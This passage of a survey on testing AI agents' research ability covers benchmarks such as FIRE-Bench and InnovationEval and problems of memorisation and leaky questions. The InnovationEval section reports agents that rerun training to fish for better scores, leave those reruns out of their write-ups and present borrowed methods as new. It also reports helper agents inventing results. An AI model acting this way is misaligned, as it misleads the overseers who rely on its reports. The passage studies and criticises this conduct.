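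These matches are better evidence of discovery than the three rediscovery tasks, since the models could not have read papers written after their training data ended. They do not give a success rate, because Du and Chung ran each question once and picked the promising findings afterwards. The testers also helped a little by suggesting that the agents look at sensitivity to training settings, which include the LoRA rank.

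### Was the answer already in the model?

Turning off web access stops an agent from looking up a paper during the test, but its model may have already read the paper in training. *TruthInsightBench* therefore claims only "protocol-level blindness". Its 40 tasks come from studies published between 2018 and 2024. The agent gets a neutral research goal and the data, but its workspace doesn't include the study's identity, conclusions or method of analysis.

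*TruthInsightBench* reports no test for memorisation, and one of its rules could reward it. The grader judges a claim's novelty only against literature from before the source study, so if a model remembered the study's conclusion and reported it, the grader would count it as new. The agents earned 83–87% of the available points for novelty. *TruthInsightBench* interprets this as a sign that the blinding works, but recall could produce the same score.

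FIRE-Bench did not block web access, but Wang and colleagues inspected the agents' records and saw no attempt to look up the papers. The table gives the two OpenHands agents' average $F_1$ scores from the comparison of papers from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Difficulty | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
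| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

If memorisation had a large effect, the agents should score higher on the earlier papers at every level, and they don't. But some of these averages come from only one or two tasks. When each level is weighted by its share of the 30 tasks, the o4-mini agent scores about 33 on both earlier and later papers, and the GPT-5 agent scores about 41 on earlier papers and 35 on later ones. With so few tasks, chance could produce a gap of that size or hide a larger one. The comparison makes it unlikely that memorisation explains most of the scores, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

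It also can't show whether a model recalled a particular result or rediscovered it. *Lost in the Middle* came out before both cutoffs and produced the highest score of any task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its simple procedure, but such a famous result would also be among the easiest to recall.

Du and Chung cannot exclude earlier exposure either, because the planning paper appeared in April 2025 and their models' training cutoffs run from January 2025 to January 2026. They reply that the models could not produce most of the findings when asked for them without any experiments, and that the competing systems failed too. This makes straightforward recall an unlikely explanation for Station's results, but a fainter memory could still help. A model that cannot state a paper's conclusion may still recognise it among a hundred experimental results and pursue it.

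Another approach is to rewrite the problem so that it no longer resembles the paper. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn the abstracts of 1,214 ICLR papers into research questions of two or three sentences. A second model criticised each question for vagueness, lost detail and hints at the solution. A solver then proposed a method in three to five sentences, without running experiments. In their NeurIPS summary of the project, Mishra and colleagues describe the aim as removing "domain-specific terminology" and presenting discoveries as conceptual puzzles.

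This rewriting should make recall harder, since Zhao and colleagues found that models recovered fewer famous algorithms when they could not write the algorithms' names. But the questions in *AInstein* still contain many technical terms, including "associative memory" and "Graph Neural Networks", so a model that had read the paper would have many cues for recalling it. Mishra and colleagues could have measured the effect of the rewriting by giving the solver both versions, but they did not. They acknowledge that some ICLR 2025 papers may have been public before the models' cutoffs, so some solutions may be memorised. For a smaller study with human judges, they used papers from ICLR 2026 instead.

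### What the question gives away

Whoever writes the task helps the model, even if it has never seen the paper. In FIRE-Bench, the *Lost in the Middle* question specifies which variable to change, much as BACON received a table with the two relevant columns. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) criticizes recent rediscoveries in physics on much the same grounds as critics of BACON did, and concludes that rediscovering a law does not guarantee that a system can contribute new understanding.

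Du and Chung's questions also reveal a good deal about the findings. They asked whether the puzzle-playing network forms internal plans, and how those plans guide its behaviour, which makes sense only if the plans exist. They also supplied the trained network, so the agents knew it was worth examining. For the low-rank paper, they asked whether the outputs have low-rank structure "that can support prediction or generation". This wording includes both the pattern and its use, yet Station recovered less than a fifth of the findings about its use. Failing with this much help is stronger evidence of a weakness than failing without it.

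*AInstein* has the clearest example of a question that points to its answer. The solver had to design an associative memory, a network that retrieves stored patterns, for hierarchical data, and was told that Euclidean representations distort deep trees. The published solution was to use hyperbolic space, whose volume grows fast enough with distance to fit a branching tree. Two models proposed this independently, and Mishra and colleagues count it as a clean rediscovery of a non-obvious idea. But the question had already ruled out Euclidean space, and hyperbolic space is a standard alternative for trees, so choosing it was the obvious next step. The models still had to work out how retrieval would function there.

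When the wording did not suggest the method, the models did worse. Another question asked how to speed up AI agents without changing their behaviour, given that they must finish each action before starting the next. In the published solution, a fast model guesses the next actions and starts on them early, a technique borrowed from computer processors. Both models proposed more conventional optimisations, such as storing results for reuse. Mishra and colleagues found this pattern more widely. Models did well when the solution used familiar methods and badly when it came from another field.

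The choice of data can also give the agent information. *TruthInsightBench* accepted a study only after reproducing at least two of its main results from the data the agent would receive. This is sensible quality control, but it guarantees that the data contain something to find.

Testers could use FIRE-Bench's trees to measure this kind of help. They could give the same agent the leaf, then the question above it, and finally the root, and see how far the score falls at each step. If an agent scored 90 when told to vary the position of a document and 10 when asked only how models use long inputs, most of the discovery would already be contained in the more specific question.

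### When the agent finds something else

An agent with more freedom is also more likely to find something that the target paper does not contain. To measure how often this happened, Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' unmatched claims into four types. They found that 76–95% contradicted the paper or had nothing to do with the question. Only 5–11% were plausible alternatives, which the paper neither supported nor contradicted. For Claude Code, these were roughly one claim in twenty.

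On these figures, the scoring rarely penalizes a good new idea. But the sorting treats the paper's finding as correct for whatever setup the agent tested. If an agent repeated *Lost in the Middle* with a newer model that uses the middle of its input well, it would correctly report a flat line, and the grader would count this as a contradiction. The subliminal-learning episode shows that a published pattern can disappear when someone changes the settings.

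Extra findings don't affect Du and Chung's score, but using a different method can lower it. At least three of the 11 findings in the planning task are largely about the original paper's methods. To get credit for them, an agent must use a probe applied to one location at a time, steer the network along a direction the probe has learned, and test the steering on levels with both a short and a long solution. An agent that proved by other means that it could change the network's plan would lose points.

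In *AInstein*, the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 70–79% of the problems according to a language-model judge, but matched the published method in only 14–19% of cases. Mishra and colleagues infer that most of its valid solutions were new alternatives. An earlier version of the paper used a looser definition that counted a close resemblance as a match, and the same model's match rate was 75–84%. Many of the supposed alternatives must therefore have been close to the original idea.

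Nobody has tried these solutions, either, whereas the published methods have at least been shown to work. Twenty AI researchers compared proposals with published abstracts and tended to judge the proposals more original and better at solving the problem, but they often disagreed with one another. Many machine learning ideas that look good in a five-sentence description fail when someone runs them, so *AInstein* is evidence that models can suggest plausible approaches, but only weak evidence that they can find ones that work.

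*TruthInsightBench* avoids the problem by giving little weight to agreement with the source study. Matching both of the study's reference findings earns at most 10 of a task's 100 points. Up to 80 points depend on how well the agent supports its own two best claims, whatever they are. A grader checks 29 items, such as whether the agent tried a simple baseline, looked for the same effect in data that should not contain it, or tested the claim on a second dataset. A well-supported finding that an effect is absent can score as highly as a positive one.

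Four agents running on the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3. They earned about 80% of the points for a traceable chain from data to conclusion, but only 11–16% of those for controls and 9–14% for robustness. In one chemistry task, the data contained sharp spikes that looked like a new physical effect. To tell whether the spikes were real, an agent had to check whether they remained under a different interpolation method, and the agents rarely made this kind of check. FIRE-Bench found the same weakness with different models and different scoring, so the weakness probably doesn't come from either benchmark's rules.

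The drawback of this design is that a language model has to judge the evidence with almost no answer key. *TruthInsightBench* used a single judge and has not yet compared that judge's scores with those of human experts.

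## Tests on findings the model cannot have read

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Du and Chung could rule out that a model had read the paper it was supposed to rediscover. Testers can avoid this problem by using a finding that is unpublished or newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. The research group Epoch AI did this with a new method for training language models. A team led from Princeton University used two unpublished machine-learning papers, and biologists at Imperial College London used an unpublished result on how genes move between bacteria. The biologists asked an AI system only for hypotheses, while the other two teams also wanted theirs to run the experiments.

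### A new training method as the target

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents the first results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. The agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Post-training means training a language model further after it has learned to predict text. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one specialised processor for about four months. It worked in a sandbox with no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

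The human result for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In SDPO, a model attempts a problem, receives feedback such as an error message, and uses it to re-estimate how likely each piece of its attempt should have been. Training moves the model's original predictions towards these better-informed ones, so that it needs the feedback less next time.

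Owen and Bye measured how much of SDPO's gain over the baseline the agent's method achieved. If the baseline solved 50% of problems and SDPO solved 60%, for example, a method that solved 53.5% would have achieved 35% of the gain. A different technique that worked as well as SDPO would have earned full marks, which avoids the difficulty FIRE-Bench has with good findings that are missing from the target paper.

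SDPO seems to have been a reasonable target. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), which came out a month later, describes a closely related method in which a model that has seen a critique acts as an "implicit teacher" for itself, so the idea was probably within reach of people who knew the field. SDPO also left room for improvement, since *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that methods of this family can settle on a model worse than the best one available.

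Of the two original agents, only GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the baseline, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from repeated runs that Owen and Bye considered out of scope. When they compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method they considered in scope, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

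### How the write-ups inflated the results

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs when they were making little progress. Scores vary randomly from run to run, so the best of many runs looks good even if the method does nothing. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's mean.

Both agents' transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the agents' methods in detail as if they were new and useful, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much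 of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

Epoch AI's staff could tell that something was wrong because they inspected the submissions closely. A laboratory that delegated the same problem would need someone to inspect every report as closely, which removes part of the reason for delegating.

### Agents that already had the idea

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models no longer had to make the discovery, but they still didn't match the original result.

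GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, although that change added little to its score. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and it still fell short of the published result.

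If an agent can't make a method work when it has the paper, it would probably have failed even if it had thought of the method itself. The original low scores are therefore weaker evidence about whether these agents can have good ideas than they seem. Sol's transcript is more direct evidence, because it shows the agent borrowing from earlier methods. An agent might also invent a method that it finds easier to implement than SDPO, so it could do better with its own idea than with a supplied one.

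Fable 5.1's run suggests that having an idea is hard to separate from carrying it out. When an experiment fails, a researcher has to decide whether the problem is the idea or the code, settings or data. Fable 5.1 had a method that was known to work, but dropped it. On an open question, an agent that gives up this easily would discard good ideas of its own and report that they don't work.

A human comparison would make the models' failure to match the SDPO paper easier to interpret. Papers often leave out details that matter, so a skilled engineer with only the paper and 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall short. That would make the failure weaker evidence that the models are poor at research.

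### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

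One of the questions is about alignment and comes from a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and others. Language models show stable patterns of behaviour, or personas, which can affect whether they cheat in training. The agent had to find out whether changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could break a persona down into traits that people can measure and control separately. It also had to test whether these traits affect a behaviour that the agent had not trained for.

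The other question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model is given a set of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new ones, but its accuracy can drop unnoticed if the new rows come from a different source. The agent had to design a method that warns of harmful drops but not of harmless changes in the data, and that uses something specific to this type of model.

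Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Each of the two agents had $3,000 for its own model usage, separate credits for experiments, and full web access. The deadline was five days, but both agents submitted papers that they judged too weak in their own reviews, so the researchers gave them another day. The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked the agents to make their papers more readable.

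The original authors rejected both papers. They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators to estimate the probability of a score of at least "weak accept", and the median estimate was 30%.

### What the agents did well

The two agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Neither got stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, though nine of eleven collaborators had expected this.

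The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. They were also interested in a side result. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training only on the *style* of such answers didn't have this effect.

The agents were also fairly honest. Their helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. After a critical AI review, the agent working on personas compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget. The comparison overturned the agent's main claim, but the agent still reported the result. This was better practice than in FIRE-Bench, where agents left out obvious controls.

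Kirgis and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about tables. It wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In InnovationEval, the same model repeated runs to raise its score and left this out of its write-up. One obvious difference between the tasks, among several, is that the model had a score to beat in InnovationEval, whereas in the shadow evaluation it had to write a paper that would convince a reviewer. An agent's honesty on one kind of test may not predict its honesty on another.

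### Where judgement failed

The agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The one working on personas had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. The first gave some positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within the first 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach.

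The agent wrote instead that no signal inside such a model could do better than existing methods. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so its individual findings were probably right. But a handful of failures cannot show that no signal would work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up may have encouraged this conclusion, since the agent had to hand in a paper and had no option to report failure.

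The agents' own reviewers found many of the right problems. For example, an AI reviewer and the human reviewer both called the personas agent's choice of traits "hand-picked". The self-reviews never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents needed to redesign the study, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. These results don't show that models can judge research better than they can do it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

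Both agents also finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and both papers ran over the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

These runs and Fable 5.1's abandoned attempt at SDPO both suggest that current agents can propose a sensible idea and write the code to test it, but draw overly strong conclusions from a weak or failed test. A benchmark that gives full marks for reaching a published conclusion can miss this weakness when the first obvious experiment happens to work.

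### How far to trust the graders

The reviewers had an interest in the outcome. They had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written the papers, and are co-authors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, commented that it "misses the point of our paper". Africa said this would not go in a formal review, but it shows how hard it is for an author to forget the original study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

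The low scores are unlikely to come from bias alone. Anyone can check compliance with the page limit by counting pages, and most of the AI reviews were also negative, although one lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues also published the full reviews, so other experts can check the reviewers' reasons.

The authors reportedly wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, but the question about tables lists four features of tabular models that an alarm should exploit, including the labelled rows they read and the gradients available when they make a prediction. Nguyen's review credits the agent with little originality beyond its choice of internal signals, citing signals based on these two features as examples. Even that credit may be too generous, because the question had already suggested both features.

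Another objection is that better software around the model would have led to better papers. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in *Nature*, an outside expert argues that the system had too few guardrails and that stricter ones would solve some of its problems. Kirgis and colleagues had run Sol in OpenAI's own agent program partly to address this objection, and saw many of the same failures. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original set-up, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run. These attempts make it less likely that the software explains all the failures, but two set-ups are a small sample.

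Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If the version of Fable 5 tested in InnovationEval had the same limits, its poor result understates what the underlying model could do.

### A hypothesis about stolen tails

The third test had a much better result. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Many have a capsid, a protein shell that holds their DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. Some stretches of DNA inside bacteria, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), can spread in a similar way. They make their own capsids but not tails. Since a tail fits only certain bacteria, biologists were puzzled by how these islands had spread to so many species.

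José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London worked on this question for years. A paper by He, Patkowski and colleagues, including Penadés, reports that the islands release tailless capsids into the environment, where the capsids pick up tails from phages that infect other species.

Before publishing, the biologists gave the problem to AI co-scientist, a Google system that uses language models to propose and rank hypotheses. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, they asked it the basic question that had driven their own work, and it could search the web. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism they had confirmed.

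The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, the notes to a podcast with two of the biologists, says the system reached the hypothesis "entirely on its own". The main objection is that Penadés's group had already published much of the answer in a 2023 paper, and that the system had received this paper. Comparing the published summaries shows how much was left to find:

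| | Claim about tails |
|---|---|
| The group's 2023 paper | The islands make their own capsids and need only phage tails to form infectious particles |
| The co-scientist's top hypothesis | The islands take tails from diverse phages, which lets them infect more hosts |
| The later experiments | Capsids without tails leave the cell and pick up tails from phages of other species |

So the idea that the islands use phage tails was not new. The system added that the tails come from many kinds of phage, and that this explains the spread between species. This is an easy inference for anyone who knows that the tail determines the host and has just been asked how the islands reach new hosts. Penadés has said that everything was already published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

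None of this leaked the answer in the way that giving BACON the sines did. The 2023 paper introduced these islands, so any researcher starting on the problem would have read it. The biologists had asked their question before they knew the answer, so the testers didn't need the result to set the task, which meets Worrall's standard. The objection is about how large a step the system took, and "entirely on its own" does exaggerate it.

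But the specialists had not taken this short step, because they had assumed that an island could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. The system may have rejected this assumption or failed to take it into account. The difference matters because a system that overlooks constraints will sometimes be right when the experts are wrong, but will more often be wrong because the constraints are real.

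The system also ranked the correct hypothesis first among the top five, which the biologists assessed, so a team testing them in order would have started with it. This is stronger evidence than a match picked out of a long list by someone who already knew the answer. Some of the other four hypotheses led to new lines of research in the biologists' laboratories.

Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years* relays a misleading BBC comparison between the system's two days and a decade of human work. The system produced a hypothesis, while the biologists also had to show that it was true. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations suggest that agents currently have the most trouble showing that a hypothesis is true, though both tested agents on machine learning, where an experiment takes hours and needs no laboratory work.

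### Comparing the three tests

| | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluations | Co-scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the testers hid the finding | Published too late for the original models' training data; no internet | Unpublished; web access allowed | Unpublished; web access allowed |
| Help that remained | A baseline to improve on | Questions written by people who knew the answer | The group's own earlier paper |
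| Cost | 3,000 GPU-hours per agent, plus checking of every claim | $3,000 of model use per agent, plus experiments and expert reviews | Two days for the system, after years of laboratory work to establish the answer |
| Cases | One method | Two questions | One question |
| Judge | A benchmark score, corrected by Epoch AI's staff | Authors of the original papers | The biologists who made the discovery |
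| Outcome | At most 15% of the human gain without knowledge of the paper | Two rejections | Top hypothesis matched |

InnovationEval has the strongest protection against leakage and the most objective score. But that score depends on one method, which may be easy or hard for a model for reasons unrelated to its general ability. The other two tests allow web access, and work similar to an unpublished finding may already be online. Du and Chung's agents and Todd Nief's team found the same pattern in subliminal learning without knowing of each other's work, and the two papers on self-distillation show how quickly similar ideas can appear. Testers who rely on an unpublished result should therefore search for near-duplicates.

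None of these tests is enough to estimate a success rate. The agents failed on all three questions that required a complete piece of research, but a system that succeeds on half of such questions would fail all three one time in eight. Still, none of the failures was close, so they are more informative than three near misses. The co-scientist's success is a single case, and scientists are more likely to write a paper about a system that found their answer than about one that didn't.

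In both the shadow evaluations and the co-scientist case, models given a well-posed question suggested hypotheses that experts found sensible. But the agents in the shadow evaluations suggested ideas like those the experts had started with, and the experts had then spent months getting further. Only the co-scientist proposed an answer that had survived testing.

### Tests that expire

A finding stays unseen only until someone publishes it and developers train a model on the paper. SDPO appeared in January 2026. By October, Epoch AI was testing models that seemed to have memorised it, so the test had stopped working for new models before the first results were out. The paper on personas is now public too, so an agent with web access could look it up. Du and Chung's exploratory questions have the same problem now that papers with matching results are available.

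Publishing the tests speeds this up. Kirgis and colleagues released their questions, the reviewers' criticisms and records of the agents' work. Other researchers need this material to check the conclusions, but training a future model on it would expose the model to what the reviewers wanted and which approaches had failed.

Expiry makes it hard to measure progress. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on InnovationEval, but Astra probably knew the answer, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from better research ability. Switching to a new paper for each generation of models avoids that problem, but the new target may be easier or harder than the old one. Testers could estimate the change in difficulty by running an older model alongside the newer one on each new target, provided that neither has seen it.

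An ordinary benchmark takes a lot of work to build but little to reuse. With unseen findings, testers have to repeat most of the work each time, including finding a suitable result and authors willing to spend days reviewing an agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI both plan to repeat their tests, but the work involved helps explain why the samples are so small.

Once models may have read a finding, a test on it can still show whether an agent can carry out an idea it already has, as Epoch AI's runs with newer models did.

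## Models trained only on older text, and worlds with invented laws

A test on an unpublished finding stops working once developers train models on the paper that reports it. Two other designs last longer. Researchers can train a model only on text from before a famous discovery, or invent a world whose laws aren't in any textbook. In both designs, people who know the answer still decide what the system gets to work with.

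### The Einstein Test

In 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld proposed the Einstein Test, in which an AI system has to reproduce a scientific breakthrough from what people knew before it. The test has four steps:

1. The developers give the testers the system's architecture, specification and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a breakthrough and collects everything known up to that point, leaving out everything later. The system may train on this collection and return to it during the test, but it gets no other outside knowledge.
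3. The testers tell the system which problems the scientists of the time were unable to solve.
4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, the team supplies the result. If the experiment was not possible, the system may suggest another approach, which the team then has to carry out.

The test ends when the system presents an answer or gives up. To pass, the system must give an answer that is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

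This design addresses two of the complaints about BACON. The developers hand over their system's design before the committee chooses the target, so they can't tune the system to it. The system can also ask for new measurements. The third step is riskier. Benrimoh and colleagues warn that the testers could become a "guiding hand" by pointing to facts that are recognizable as important only in hindsight.

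Their own example shows how easily this can happen. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. This gives the system the most surprising part of the answer, because in 1905 time dilation was part of the discovery. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, recounts that earlier physicists such as Henri Poincaré already had a formula for the time of a moving observer but called that time fictitious. Einstein's step was to treat it as real time.

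Benrimoh and colleagues hope that the test can also help predict whether a system can make new discoveries. They describe a prospective version, in which a system gets all current knowledge and must produce a new breakthrough. They argue that a system that passes the historical test may have the potential to pass the prospective one, because the past is the best predictor of the future. They leave it to others to decide how many breakthroughs a system should have to reproduce.

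The two versions would test different models. A model trained only on text from before 1905 would need retraining on modern text before it could do modern research, so a pass would be evidence about the developers' method of building models. It would be strong evidence, because a method that produced relativity from the text available in 1905 would probably also produce something valuable from modern text. A failure would be much weaker evidence, since there may be too little old text to train a strong model. In a test with leakage, by contrast, a failure is more informative than a pass.

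Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 to train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

### A model from before 1900

In a similar experiment, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. The model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and its training text contained about 22 billion tokens (word fragments).

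Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*, describes the attempt. Hla told the model about phenomena that physicists could observe at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which someone in a closed elevator accelerating through space feels the same pull as someone standing on Earth.

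In its best answer on the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets of energy, but the model did not develop it. Most of its attempts failed. It could write plausible physics prose, but it was usually imitating old texts and did not understand how the phenomena were related.

Even the answer about pulses is weak evidence. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and nineteenth-century physics books discussed that theory, so the model may have repeated an old idea. A reader who knows about photons will also notice the sentence about pulses and overlook the rest.

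The elevator thought experiment, which Einstein arrived at only after 1900, was a very large hint because it contains the main idea behind general relativity. Failure with this much help would count against a strong model, but Hla's model is so small that its failure is weak evidence about what larger ones could do.

### Larger models, and later text that slips in

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, about twelve times as much text as Hla used. *Time Machine Experiments*, from September 2026, still counts talkie among the largest models of this kind. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby project that produced a much smaller model, with 340 million parameters, for about $80.

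Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or the theoretical computing machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. So far they have tested something simpler. They showed their models a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Given 100 tries at each problem, the models solved a few, always with a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One model received a program that shifts every letter forward by five places and wrote the reverse program by changing a plus to a minus. The model was not recalling the answer, since no text from 1930 contains Python, but a change this small is far from an invention like the helicopter.

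Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be much weaker than the ones that failed to match a human training method in Epoch AI's test.

Text quality is another limit, because all of the text was transcribed from paper. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

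Later text also gets in when documents have the wrong date or when editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie could name the president of the United States in 1936, and the current one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A few footnotes about curved space could spoil a test on general relativity.

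Modern knowledge can also enter when a model is taught to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues started from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers. They acknowledge that this affects talkie's behaviour, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. In a physics test, a modern judge might also reward answers that sound like modern physics.

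It is also difficult to check whether later text has leaked into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, whose cutoff falls two years before Einstein finished general relativity. The paper tests the model on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, since recall of events after the cutoff would show a leak. A second check measures how surprising a description of each event is to the model. Levine and colleagues made the same measurement on nearly 5,000 events and found that the descriptions become more surprising to talkie after 1930.

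But a rise in surprise doesn't prove that the cutoff holds. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies a similar check to a model of classical Chinese, using chronicles that historians compiled after the model's cutoff, but surprise also rose in a model whose training text included one of those chronicles. Asking about well-known events can also miss later text, because a model could fail every question about wars and presidents even if its training text included a later physics footnote.

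### Hiding the answer from a modern model

*Time Machine Experiments* warns that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier knowledge cutoff does not reliably work, especially when the later knowledge is related to the question only through cause and effect. This is a reason to train a model from scratch on older text instead.

Testers can also disguise the historical episode. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model two rival accounts of the same evidence and asked which one reinterpreted it, a question that guessing would get right half the time. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model saw each pair in three versions: one with the original names, one with every name replaced, and one with the names replaced and without the statistics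 on how well each account fitted the data.

| Episode | Original names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without the names, the model did no better than chance overall. The exception was relativity, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the variables are called. Removing the names can therefore fail to disguise a famous theory if its formula is just as well known.

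Accuracy fell just as sharply on the two invented episodes, which have no history to remember, so the fall from 87% to 48% is not a reliable measure of how much the model was remembering. Names also tell a reader what the quantities are, so removing them would make the problem harder for anyone.

### Could a language model make Einstein's jump?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models could not have invented general relativity, and that the obstacle is structural. The argument uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished:

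- Deduction applies a rule to a case and works out what must follow.
- Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a cause, or a new rule, that would explain it.

Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction. But induction needs data that the existing theory gets wrong, and in 1907 there was hardly any. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall equally fast, as Newton's theory assumes. The one known anomaly was the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that only looked for a compact description of the data might also have kept Newton's theory and added Vulcan.

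Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. But it could not make the "jump" from experience to new axioms, which Einstein made by imagining what a falling person would feel. Language models have no such experience, so Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

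Zahavy says that nothing in the data would have prompted a model to replace Newton's theory, but also that a model could plausibly notice the conflict between Newton's theory and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. The second claim weakens the first, because that conflict, which a model could find by reading, is a reason to look for a new theory.

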